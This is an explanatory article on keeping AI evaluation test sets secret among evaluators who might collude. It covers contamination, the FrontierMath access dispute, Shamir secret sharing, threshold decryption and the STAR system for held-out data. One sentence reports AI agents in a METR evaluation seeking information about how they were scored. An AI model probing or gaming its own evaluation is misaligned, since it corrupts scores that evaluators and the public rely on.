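# Sharing hidden AI test sets among evaluators who might collude

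## Hidden test sets, the people who hold them, and how secrecy is lost

A hidden evaluation set is a collection of test questions or tasks, with their answers, that a testing organisation keeps secret from the developers of the AI systems it tests. Customers, investors and governments use test scores to compare these systems, and a score means little if the developer saw the questions beforehand. Examination boards have the same problem with human candidates, but it is worse for AI because a model can memorise a whole test during training, and because the tester must often send the questions to the company whose model is being tested. Encryption can prevent some of these leaks. It can also divide control of the set among several organisations, so that no small group of them can open it. How much protection this gives depends on who the parties are, what each of them sees, and which of them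 might act together.

### Why testers hide the items

An item is one test question or task together with its answer or scoring rule. Contamination occurs when items, or text close to them, enter a model's training data. The model can then reproduce an answer from that data, so its score measures memory as well as skill.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early case in which GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, solved ten of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, collect further signs, including audits that found over 45% overlap on question-answering benchmarks. In another test, GPT-4 inferred masked answers from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions, in 57%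 of cases. None of these figures shows how much memory raised any score. The newer Codeforces problems may have been harder, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

Test answers can still leak into training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds and runs AI benchmarks, published a test of 68 unsolved mathematics problems in 2026 and expects solutions to reach training data eventually (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*). When it scores a model, it leaves out any problem solved before that model's training data ends. This works when a solution appears on a known date. But an ordinary exam question has an answer from the start, so the tester can't filter by date and has to keep the question secret.

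A developer can also spoil a test by overfitting to it, without training on any of its items. If the developer measures every new version of its model on the same items and keeps whichever version scores best, its choices gradually fit those items instead of the ability they are meant to measure. Unlike contamination, which happens through the training data, overfitting happens through the developer's decisions, so a promise not to train on the test does not prevent it.

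Truong and colleagues model benchmarking as a game in which the benchmark's creator first fixes how it will reward results and the developer then decides where to put its effort. A developer that knows the test items may find it easiest to raise its score by working on those items, but one that cannot see them has to improve across the whole field they might come from. The argument borrows from work on people who alter their features to get a better result from a classifier. Braverman and Garg showed in 2020 that the best balance between accuracy and the burden of those alterations requires some randomness in the evaluation. A hidden test that changes from run to run looks random to the developer. Truong and colleagues concede that such results depend on the modelling assumptions, in particular on whether the developer responds by gaming the test or by making a better model.

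### The parties

Item authors write the questions and know the answers. Evaluators are organisations that test models and may hold all or part of a hidden set. The model owner is the organisation that controls the model under test. The public sees only the published results and has to decide whether to believe them. One organisation may fill several of these roles, and a model owner may pay for the test.

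Suppose five evaluators, A, B, C, D and E, share a hidden set of 500 items and agree that any three of them can open it together but no two can. They can enforce this rule with secret sharing, a cryptographic method for dividing a secret into pieces. Three is the threshold, the smallest number of holders who can recover the secret together. The set stays usable if two evaluators lose their pieces or close down, and two dishonest evaluators cannot open it by themselves.

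### Storage, testing and publication

Secrecy can fail at three moments: while the set lies in storage, while a model is answering it, and when evaluators publish results.

The familiar failures happen while the test set is in storage. An intruder copies the file, an employee opens it out of curiosity, or somebody uploads it to a public code repository by mistake. Encryption and secret sharing address failures at this stage. In the example, a thief who breaks into B's computers should get nothing readable.

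Testing a model requires giving it the plain text of each item. Most commercial models run on their owner's machines, and evaluators reach them through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request contains the full question, and Truong and colleagues point out that the owner may log it, store it or let it end up in later training data. They contrast this with the SAT, the American college admission test, whose candidates have limited memories and are unlikely to spread much of what they read.

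However securely the five evaluators store their 500 items, one complete run through an API sends all 500 questions to the model owner's servers. The owner does not receive the answers, because the evaluators do the scoring, but it could work out many of them or pay experts to do so. Even without answers, the questions show the owner what to train the model to do. A contract can forbid logging, but the evaluators cannot directly check whether the owner complies. To close this gap, they would have to change where and how the model runs, for instance by putting the model and the items together in an enclave, a hardware-protected environment whose contents its operator is not supposed to be able to read.

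The model under test can also cause trouble. In July 2026, AI agents in an evaluation sought information about how it scored them, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

Published results leak information about the hidden set more slowly. One score out of 500 reveals very little about any item, but a developer who submits many versions and learns each time which did better gets guidance from the hidden set.

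### FrontierMath and custody by one body

Epoch AI produces and runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems written and vetted by mathematicians. OpenAI, whose models Epoch tests on the benchmark, paid for it, and the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the statements and solutions for all but a holdout set. Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else.

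The contract also barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's part in the project without OpenAI's consent. Epoch asked for consent before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received it only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of o3, the model that then set a record on FrontierMath. Epoch then named its sponsor but did not explain who had access to the problems. Many of the contributing mathematicians had not known of OpenAI's involvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cites a forum post saying that they had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential and that most believed only Epoch would use their work.

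The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* appeared on the discussion site LessWrong in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the two organisations had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the material in training. One commenter told Epoch to get that in writing. Another post, *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, makes the more important objection that a model owner can benefit from access without training on the items. The owner can use them to choose between versions of its model, which is overfitting. The verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training.

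Epoch responded by promising to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. It also prepared a set of 50 problems for which it would give OpenAI the statements but not the solutions. Later, it added a tier of even harder problems (Tier 4) and withheld some of them from OpenAI entirely. The table shows the arrangement in March 2026, with scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

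| Private problems | Number | What OpenAI held | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, not held out | 237 | Statements and solutions | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Statements only | 42% |
| Tier 4, not held out | 28 | Statements and solutions | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | Neither | 55% |

If access to FrontierMath problems had helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the problems OpenAI holds than on those held out. GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points better on them in Tiers 1–3 but much worse in Tier 4, and Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI holds and 10 of the 20 held out. Epoch AI concluded in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* that there was "no evidence of over-fitting".

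That is a fair reading, but the check is weak. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, chance could plausibly explain a gap of less than roughly 15 percentage points, so the check would miss a smaller benefit. It also assumes that the two groups are equally hard. OpenAI's models have repeatedly done better on the held-out part of Tier 4, which suggests that those problems may be easier. If they are, that would hide some of the advantage the check is meant to find.

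The holdout has also been exposed to model owners, as happens in any test run through their services. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because its usual connection kept timing out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* reports that some months earlier Epoch had entered all 48 private Tier 4 problems into the web apps of GPT-5 Pro, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy. The statements of the 20 held-out problems, but not their solutions, therefore passed through the systems of three model owners, including OpenAI. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the companies kept the text.

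The present arrangement dates from 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath. It has 338 problems (295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4), of which twelve are public. The counts in the table predate the correction. OpenAI still has "exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark", according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch has different terms for a separate collection of unsolved research problems. Anyone may pay for access to the programs that check solutions, and Epoch commits in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* to granting that access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity".

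### Should one curator hold the test?

Private curators are organisations that write and hold hidden tests and score models on them. They arose because public tests leak. A good curator can pay experts to write new questions and judge the answers. A single organisation that holds a test can also earn wide trust. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software on images that it keeps from the vendors, often even after an evaluation has ended. Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST as high, because it is a neutral government body, but rate trust in SEAL, the private leaderboards of the data company Scale AI, as only moderate.

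Much of that difference comes from money. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a critique on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, points to curators who rank the models of leading AI firms that are also their clients. It also warns of a bias that can arise even if everyone acts in good faith. A curator that sells training data may have expert annotators with particular tastes, and when they judge answers, they will tend to favour models trained on the curator's data. Wohnig and colleagues object to the concentration of authority itself, because the curator alone decides who may take the test, when the items change and how to score them.

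Secrecy also keeps outsiders from correcting errors in a test set. In May 2026, a year and a half after FrontierMath's launch, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it repaired 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Outside mathematicians might have caught many of these errors sooner if they had been able to see the problems. Secrecy has this drawback under any form of custody, including one in which five evaluators hold encrypted items they never read.

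Truong and colleagues propose keeping the content private and publishing the design, meaning what the test measures, how scoring works, and what evidence connects the score to the ability in question. A published design helps outsiders spot a slanted test but not a wrong answer in the key, and they must still take the curator's word that nobody has received an early copy. Dividing custody among several evaluators would remove the need to trust any one of them with the stored set, but they might collude.

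### What collusion means

Parties collude when they pool what they hold or know against the rules of the arrangement. Such a group is a coalition, and it may consist of evaluators alone or include a model owner, an item author or a former employee. Wohnig and colleagues also use "collusion" for benchmark creators who assemble a test that suits a model they favour, which is a different wrong because it does not require anyone to share a secret.

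If the five evaluators had divided the 500 items, 100 to each, A and B could pool theirs. Each would then know 200 items, or 40% of the test, and could leak all 200. Under the three-of-five rule, A and B could not read any items even if they combined everything they had stored, unless they recruited a third evaluator.

An evaluator might also pass items to a model owner, perhaps one that buys other services from it. Suppose D has read 100 of the 500 items during legitimate testing and sends them to the owner of a model that would score 40% without the leak. If the model then reproduces all 100 answers and still gets 40% of the other 400 items right, it answers 100 + 160 = 260 items correctly, and its score rises to 52%. In general, when a fraction *f* of the items leaks and the honest score is *p*, the new score is *f* + (1 − *f*)*p*. If the 200 items that A and B pooled were leaked instead,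 the score would be 64%. Gains of this size can reorder a leaderboard, and readers can't tell them from real progress using the published score alone.

In the third case, an engineer who has run tests at E for two years takes a job with a model owner. She has copied nothing and may mean no harm, but she remembers which topics come up, what form the answers take and where the scoring is strict. She will find it hard not to use this when her new colleagues ask what their model should practise. A confidentiality agreement can forbid her to repeat an item, but it is much harder to enforce when she acts on a hunch about what to work on next. Changing the encryption keys after she leaves does not affect what she remembers, which loses its value only as the evaluators replace the items.

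## Splitting one test set among five evaluators

If each evaluator holds a different 100 of the 500 items, A and B can pool 200, and if E loses its copy, 100 items are gone. Giving each item to more than one evaluator protects against loss but increases what evaluators can gain by colluding.

### Dividing the items

Suppose each of 500 items goes to two evaluators. Five evaluators form ten pairs, so an even split gives each pair 50 items and each evaluator 200. If A and B pool their items, they lack only those given to pairs drawn from C, D and E. There are three such pairs, with 150 items between them, so A and B hold 350. If C joins them, they lack only the 50 items that D and E share, and the three hold 450.

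The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *n* evaluators each receive items so that every item has *r* holders, spread evenly over all possible groups of *r*. A coalition of *c* evaluators misses an item only if all of its holders are among the *n* − *c* outsiders. Writing C(*n*, *r*) for the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*, the coalition holds this fraction of the set:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *r*) / C(*n*, *r*)

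| Evaluators acting together | One holder per item | Two holders per item | Three-of-five sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 350 | 0 |
| 3 | 300 | 450 | 500 |
| 4 | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The table also shows how many items honest evaluators can still use when others drop out. If two of the five close down, the remaining three can open 300, 450 or 500 items, depending on the method. Any group can open the same items whether its members are running an agreed test or cheating.

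With two holders per item, two colluders can give a model 350 of the 500 answers. If the model learned them all, its score would rise from an honest 40% to 82%. Three-of-five sharing gives two colluders nothing, but it is the worst of the three methods against three colluders, who get the whole set. It also prevents an honest evaluator from running a test alone, which both ways of dividing the set allow.

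### Shamir's scheme

Enforcing the three-of-five rule with padlocks would take ten locks on one cabinet. To stop any two evaluators from opening it together, each pair needs a lock to which only the other three have keys, so each evaluator carries six keys. The numbers grow quickly as more people are added. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle in which any six of eleven scientists, but no fewer, must be able to open a cabinet, which takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir's own method instead gives each person a single number.

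The scheme relies on the fact that three points, but no fewer, determine a quadratic curve. The dealer, the party that creates the secret, hides it in a quadratic and gives each evaluator one point on the curve as a share. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Modulo 17, for example, 19 becomes 2.

Let the secret be 11. The dealer draws two random numbers between 0 and 16, say 3 and 5, and forms f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x². The secret is f(0), which nobody receives.

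| Evaluator | x | 11 + 3x + 5x² | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 37 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 65 | 14 |
| D | 4 | 103 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 151 | 15 |

A, B and C recover the secret by computing 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). For any quadratic a + bx + cx², the terms in b add up to 3 − 6 + 3 = 0 and the terms in c to 3 − 12 + 9 = 0, so only a, the secret, remains. With their shares, this gives 3×2 − 3×3 + 14 = 11. Other trios use different multipliers. For example, C, D and E compute 10×14 − 15×1 + 6×15 = 215, which also leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17.

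A and B alone know only that the secret equals C's share minus 3. C's share could be any of the seventeen possible numbers, so the secret could be too. For example, if the secret were 0, the polynomial 11x + 8x² would have given A and B the same shares, 2 and 3. For each candidate secret, exactly one choice of the dealer's two random numbers produces those shares. All seventeen candidates are therefore equally likely, and more computing power would not help A and B narrow them down.

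This argument depends on allowing 0 as the multiplier of x² and on working modulo 17. If the dealer forbade 0 to make the curve a true quadratic, A and B could rule out 1 as the secret, because the only curve with that secret that fits their shares is the straight line 1 + x. Ordinary whole-number arithmetic would also leak information. A and B would hold 19 and 37, and twice A's share minus B's share equals the secret minus an even number. Since the result is 1, they would know that the secret is odd. They could not infer this modulo 17, because every number is then twice some number.

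In a real system, the secret is typically a 256-bit encryption key, and the prime is larger than the secret. A and B would have a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of guessing that key, compared with 1 in 17 for the toy secret.

### A separate key for every item

Shamir's method could split the text of the items directly, but each share would be as long as the text, so it is easier to encrypt the items and split the keys. Benchmark creators already use encryption, mostly to keep test files out of training data scraped from the web. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that an exposed private key undoes this protection. Under three-of-five sharing, an intruder would need to steal shares from three organisations to get a key.

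In the full design, the dealer encrypts each of the 500 items under its own random key and splits every key into five shares. All five evaluators keep a copy of the encrypted items, which do not need to stay secret. Each evaluator also holds and must guard 500 key shares of 32 bytes each, or 16 kilobytes in all. The dealer then deletes the keys and its unencrypted copy of the items.

Each item has its own key, so the evaluators can open one batch per round. A single key for the whole set would expose all 500 items to whoever ran the first test. After a model owner has fixed the version to be tested, a public random draw selects, say, 50 items. Three evaluators send their shares of those 50 keys to the machine that runs the test, and the other 450 items stay encrypted. Testing on fewer items makes the score less precise. For a model whose true rate is 40%, the standard error is about 7 percentage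 points with 50 items, compared with about 2 for the full set.

The batch limit works only if the evaluators respect it. A, B and C together hold enough shares to open all 500 items at any time, and the mathematics doesn't restrict them to the 50 in the draw. Batches protect against theft from the machine that runs the test and against carelessness during a round.

No AI benchmark in regular use is known to divide control of its test items among independent evaluators so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to reveal the items. The components of such a system are well established, and online elections have used several of them, so much of the practical evidence about how these arrangements fail comes from elections.

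### Choosing the threshold

With a threshold of *t* among *n* evaluators, the test set stays secret from *t* − 1 colluders and usable when *n* − *t* evaluators are absent. These two numbers add up to *n* − 1. For five evaluators, raising the threshold from three to four protects against a third colluder but allows only one absentee instead of two. Tolerating both more colluders and more absentees requires adding evaluators, who help only if they are independent of the rest.

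A high threshold forced the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) to void an online election in 2025. Three trustees held the keys, and the system needed all three to decrypt the result, so that no two could collude. One of them, Moti Yung, lost his key, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement that Gutmann reposted in *When your security is too secure* (2025). heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers had apparently thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

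For the repeat election, IACR chose a two-of-three rule. That tolerates one lost key but lets two trustees collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. When a reader raised this under the Schneier on Security post, someone replied that the association needed three of five. A three-of-five rule would have kept the protection against two colluders and tolerated two lost keys.

The threshold also determines how many evaluators it takes to block a test. If all five must contribute shares, a single evaluator whose client is about to do badly could withhold its own and stop the round. If any three are enough, three evaluators would have to refuse. Shamir recommends choosing the numbers so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can stop them.

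Organisers may be tempted to keep spare copies of the shares. In *REACTIVE*, a study of the people who hold election keys, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira observe that the public will tend to blame the organiser when a trustee loses a key. This gives even an organiser with no wish to read votes a reason to collect copies of every key. The 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, used a threshold system, yet the organisers also exported the keys to thumb drives and put them in the election administrator's safe. An evaluation coordinator who kept such a backup could open all 500 items alone, whatever the threshold.

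### Requiring different kinds of evaluator

A plain threshold treats all evaluators alike. Suppose A, B and C are commercial testing laboratories that sell services to model owners, D is a government institute and E is a university. With a three-of-five threshold, the laboratories can open the whole test set without D or E.

One remedy is to give some evaluators more shares than others, as Shamir suggested for companies in which a president's approval should count for more than an executive's. Here the dealer can make twelve shares, give two to each laboratory and three each to D and E, and set the threshold at seven. The three laboratories hold six shares together, as do D and E, so neither group can open the set alone. Any other three evaluators hold seven or eight shares and can open it. However, the set is locked if both D and E are unavailable, whereas under the plain rule the three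 laboratories could still have opened it.

Weights cannot express every rule. Suppose the evaluators also worry that D and E depend on the same government for money, so they decide that opening the test set requires at least two laboratories and at least one of D and E. Two laboratories and D can then open it but three laboratories cannot, so D needs more weight than a laboratory. One laboratory with D and E cannot open it either, so E needs less weight than a laboratory. But D and E are interchangeable under the rule, so E also needs more weight than a laboratory, and no weights can meet both requirements.

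The dealer can meet the rule by splitting the key into two random numbers that add up to it, such as 11 = 4 + 7. It shares the 4 among the three laboratories so that any two can recover it, using a straight line such as 4 + 6x, which gives them 10, 16 and 5 modulo 17. D and E each receive the 7. Even if all three laboratories collude, they recover only the 4, and every value of the key remains possible without the 7. Ghodosi, Pieprzyk and Safavi-Naini, in *Secret sharing in multilevel and compartmented groups*, build their scheme for separate groups this way, recovering a partial secret within each group and then combining them. The idea of requiring parties who cannot stand in for one another goes back to Simmons, in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*.

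Such a rule works only if the evaluators are labelled correctly. If a model owner pays for E's research, the scheme will still accept E as the independent voice. Splitting keys can also create less independence than it appears to, as Switzerland's online voting system shows. Swiss Post holds four of the keys on four machines, each with a different operating system, so one software flaw is unlikely to expose them all. But Benaloh and colleagues note that the teams running those machines all seem to work under Swiss Post's authority. The cantons that organise the elections hold further keys, which may add more independence than the four machines do, although the cantons may still rely on software from Swiss Post.

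### Checking the shares

Plain secret sharing assumes an honest and careful dealer. If the dealer sends D a wrong number, by mistake or on purpose, nobody finds out until the day of the test. A, B and C can still open the item, but any trio that includes D gets a useless key.

Evaluators can also cheat during an opening. Suppose A and B reveal their shares, 2 and 3, and C then announces 10 instead of its true share, 14. A and B compute 3×2 − 3×3 + 10 = 7, which is the wrong key, while C privately computes the right one from its true share.

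Verifiable secret sharing lets everyone detect such errors. It uses commitments, which are published values that fix data without revealing it. In a common version, the dealer raises one number to the power of each coefficient of the polynomial and publishes the results. The toy example can use powers of 8 modulo 103, which repeat every seventeen steps and so match exponents modulo 17. For the coefficients 11, 3 and 5, the dealer publishes 8¹¹ = 23, 8³ = 100 and 8⁵ = 14, all modulo 103.

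A now checks its share, 2. It computes 8² = 64, then multiplies the three published values, 23 × 100 × 14 = 32,200, which also leaves 64 after division by 103. The results match because multiplying powers adds their exponents, and A's share is the sum of the three coefficients. B uses the second value twice and the third four times in its multiplication, because its share is the polynomial's value at x = 2. If the dealer had sent A a 6, A would have found 8⁶ = 9 and complained. The same check exposes C when it announces 10 at the opening.

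These commitments weaken the secrecy slightly. Anyone can find the toy secret by trying exponents until 8 raised to one of them gives 23. With numbers of realistic size, no known method can do this in a feasible time on ordinary computers, but secrecy now depends on that difficulty, so unlimited computing power would break it. A variant by Torben Pedersen keeps the secrecy unconditional by adding a second random polynomial.

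The check proves that the shares are consistent with each other, but it doesn't test the content of the items. A dealer could correctly share the key to a blank file, or to a question with a wrong answer. To look for such faults, the evaluators can open a random sample of items at the start and then discard them. If a tenth of the 500 items were faulty, a sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one faulty item. If the dealer had tampered with only three or four items, the sample would probably miss them.

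### Removing the dealer

A dealer that shares everything correctly still knows all 500 items and their keys. The threshold restricts only the evaluators, so the dealer could sell the set the next day. The evaluators cannot confirm that the dealer has deleted its copies.

The evaluators can at least create a key that nobody ever holds. In distributed key generation, each evaluator acts as a dealer, drawing its own random quadratic, sending every other evaluator one point on it, and publishing commitments that the others use to check their points. Each evaluator then adds up its five points, including the one from its own quadratic. The sum of five quadratics is also a quadratic, so these totals are shares of a joint secret, which equals the sum of the evaluators' five individual secrets. Nobody has computed that sum, but anyone can multiply the published values to get the matching public key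 and encrypt with it.

Each author can now encrypt an item under a fresh key, encrypt that key under the evaluators' joint public key, and send both. If 25 authors write 20 items each, no author knows more than 4% of the set. Somebody also has to check the items, because inadequate checking can leave many errors, as it did in FrontierMath. An editor who reads all 500 items is as dangerous as a dealer, so the evaluators would have to divide the editing as well.

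The evaluators use threshold decryption to open an item without assembling the joint key. In this example, the joint secret is again 11, the shares are those in the table, and the public key is 8¹¹ = 23 modulo 103. An item's author draws a random number, say 7, multiplies the item's key by 23⁷ = 76, and publishes the product with 8⁷ = 72. Anyone who can work out the 76 can divide the product by it to get the item's key.

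A, B and C each raise 72 to the power of their own share and obtain 34, 79 and 30. They raise these numbers to the multipliers from before and multiply the results, which gives 34³ × 79⁻³ × 30 = 76 modulo 103. No one has revealed a share or learned the joint key, 11, so they can use the same shares for the next item. If the evaluators had reassembled the key instead, anyone who saw it could have opened every remaining item.

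During key generation, the last evaluator to publish can wait for the others' values and choose its own so that the product is a public key whose secret it already knows. In Pedersen's widely used protocol, the honest participants detect this only if there are at least as many of them as the threshold. With a threshold of three out of five and two cheats, the three honest evaluators can detect it. If the group had raised the threshold to four for greater safety, the same two cheats could take control of the key. The remedy is to make every participant prove that it knows the secret behind its published value, or commit to the value before seeing the others. Benaloh and colleagues found that one of the few published protocols of this kind for elections lacked such a step, although it came with a security proof. The voting system Belenios cites that protocol but avoids the flaw because it requires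 an additional proof from each trustee.

Their larger complaint is that trustees often press the buttons they are told to press, using the organiser's devices and software. That software could copy every key, and if it requested extra decryptions, probably nobody would notice. Five evaluators who all ran the coordinator's software would face the same risks. A request for 60 items in a round of 50 might go unnoticed unless each evaluator's own program compared it with the public draw and kept a log. Professional AI evaluators should manage this better than volunteers at a county election, but they would still have to pay for and maintain separate software for a task that takes a few minutes per round.

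### What readers keep

Evaluators remember the items they read, as the engineer at E did, and their knowledge adds up over the rounds. Suppose the five use up the set in ten rounds of 50 items, with each of the ten possible trios opening one batch. If all three members see the plain text, every item has three readers, and the formula for divided items applies again with *r* = 3. Two colluders then know 1 − C(3, 3)/C(5, 3) = 9/10 of the set, or 450 items, without breaking any encryption.

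Colluders learn fewer items if only one evaluator reads each batch. Two others send that evaluator their partial decryptions privately and never see the items. If the five take turns reading, each reads 100 items over the ten rounds. Two colluders then know 200 items between them, as many as if the dealer had given each evaluator 100 items at the start.

Retiring items after one round keeps this knowledge from spoiling later tests. The evaluators would also have to fix every model version beforehand and test all competing models in the same round, because a reader could otherwise pass the batch to a company whose turn came a week later. At 50 items a round, the set lasts ten rounds, and the authors must write 50 new items for every further round. Replacing the shares from time to time protects against gradual theft, but only for items that haven't been opened.

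To reuse items safely, the evaluators would need to run the tests without anyone reading the items. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) built a system for computing scores on protected items, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google model inside an enclave without showing Google the questions. In both cases, the organisation that supplies the test may still know its contents.

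## STAR: research institutions that jointly guard held-out data

Scientists who share datasets also risk false findings when they test the same data repeatedly. They usually judge a finding by its p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, and many fields accept a finding when its p-value is below 0.05. A researcher who tests 64 effects that don't exist should expect about three to pass at that level. If she reports only those three, which is called p-hacking, her readers never learn about the other 61 tests. When many teams work on the same data, no team knows how many tests the others have run.

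MIMIC-III is a public database on about 40,000 critical-care patients. Its owners could have released 30,000 records for exploration, held back 10,000, and required every finding to pass again on those 10,000 before publication. *CUSTODES* (Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which several institutions jointly guard the held-back records and none can read them. An October 2019 revision renamed the system STAR and changed much of its cryptography. The team built and timed a prototype, but described deployment only as something they envisioned.

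### Simpler ways to guard the data

The owner, or another trusted authority, could keep the records and run tests on request, as Epoch AI does with FrontierMath. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues object that this burdens the owner, and that researchers have to trust whoever runs the tests to judge every hypothesis fairly and apply the statistical rules correctly. They make a similar objection to a method by Dwork and colleagues that adds noise to each answer, because it still depends on one party to keep the data secret and to stop answering after a set number of questions.

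They also reject running the tests inside an enclave, because everyone would have to trust the chip and its manufacturer, and one flaw in the hardware could expose the whole dataset.

Secure multi-party computation lets parties compute a result from private inputs and learn only that result, so no single institution has to be trusted with all the data. The institutions could divide the records into shares and carry out each test jointly. This is slow, especially with servers on different continents, because every multiplication of two secret values requires messages between the institutions. The first version of the system relied heavily on this method. A t-test on 10,000 rows needed 47,615 joint multiplications, and a chi-squared test with 20 categories needed 552,330.

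### Calculating on encrypted data

In STAR, the researcher does most of the calculation. She can do it without seeing the records because the owner encrypts them with homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone calculate on encrypted numbers without the key. The result is also encrypted, and only the key holders can read it.

The toy key from the five-evaluator example shows how this works. The joint secret is 11, the public key is 8¹¹ = 23, and all arithmetic is modulo 103. To encrypt the number 2, the owner draws a random number, say 3, and publishes the pair 8³ = 100 and 8² × 23³ = 8. To encrypt 4, it draws 6 and publishes 8⁶ = 9 and 8⁴ × 23⁶ = 64. Anyone can now multiply the two pairs to get 100 × 9 = 76 and 8 × 64 = 100, which together encrypt the sum. The key holders raise 76 to the power of 11, which gives 34, and divide 100 by 34 to get 9. Since 9 is 8⁶, they learn that the sum is 6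 without decrypting the 2 or the 4.

This scheme can add encrypted numbers but cannot multiply them together, and computing a correlation requires multiplication. STAR therefore uses somewhat homomorphic encryption, which allows many additions but only two or three multiplications in a row. Fully homomorphic encryption removes this limit by periodically refreshing the encrypted numbers, an operation called bootstrapping, but it is much slower.

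### From encrypted records to a public result

The owner encrypts the held-out records and publishes them with a description, including the number of rows and the type and range of each column. The owner gives each institution's server part of the decryption key and can then go offline.

Suppose a researcher uses a t-test to check whether two groups of patients differ in blood pressure. The test divides the difference between the two averages by a measure of how much the values vary. She calculates the numerator and the denominator from the encrypted records on her own machine. Encrypted division would take a long chain of multiplications, so she sends both numbers, still encrypted, to the servers. The servers convert the numbers into shares, do the division using a multi-party protocol called SPDZ, and reveal only the quotient. Anyone can work out the p-value from that.

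Before decrypting what a researcher sends, the servers must check that the numbers come from the test she named. Otherwise, she could send one patient's encrypted age as the numerator and an encrypted 1 as the denominator, and the quotient would be the patient's age. The servers can check by repeating her calculation, because the encrypted records are public.

Each result goes into a public log that nobody can alter. An entry gives the test's place in the sequence, the kind of test and the result. Anyone reading a researcher's paper can look up the finding and see every test that came before it. In the first version of the system, researchers also had to post each request before the calculation began, so there was a record of abandoned tests too.

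If a test statistic would reveal too much about the data, the servers can compare it with the significance threshold while it is still secret and publish only whether the result is significant.

### Who has to be honest

Decryption requires every server, so the records stay secret as long as at least one server is honest. The log needs an honest majority if the servers maintain it themselves. The owner must not collude with researchers, because it has the unencrypted records and could let them test hypotheses in private.

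The table compares this arrangement with three-of-five sharing for five servers that also keep the log.

| | STAR | Three-of-five sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding servers that still cannot read the data | 4 | 2 |
| Colluding servers that still cannot falsify the log | 2 | 2 |
| Absent servers that still leave testing possible | 0 | 2 |

The all-must-agree rule also helps keep the log complete, because no test can produce a result without the honest server, which can require that it be recorded. Under three-of-five sharing, three colluders could decrypt results without recording them.

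The drawback is that one server can stop all testing, as with any rule that requires every key holder to take part. In a simple joint decryption, the last server to contribute can also work out the result from the others' contributions before deciding whether to send its own.

Servers may also drop out without bad intent. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) lists loss of interest, failed devices and denial-of-service attacks among the reasons. A lost key, like the one that voided the IACR election, would make STAR's encrypted records unreadable. The owner could encrypt its original copy again under new keys, but the five evaluators could not do this if their dealer had deleted the plain text of the 500 items.

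The first version of the system did allow any sufficiently large group to decrypt, and it assumed that the colluders were too few to form one. It also assumed that all participants would follow the protocol, even if they were curious about the data. Threshold homomorphic encryption has since become fast. *Tulva* (Cini, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme whose key holders need not be online at the same time. With 512 holders, any 16 of whom can decrypt, preparing an encrypted result took half a second, computing one holder's contribution took 3.7 milliseconds, and combining the contributions took half a millisecond. However, the scheme relies on a trusted dealer to create the keys. A three-of-five STAR would also need a different way to divide, because SPDZ requires every server to take part.

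### Alpha-investing

A log counts the tests researchers have run but doesn't establish which findings to believe, so STAR uses alpha-investing, a procedure that Foster and Stine published in 2008. The dataset starts with a budget, typically 0.05, which determines how small the next p-value must be. A discovery adds to the budget and a failed test reduces it.

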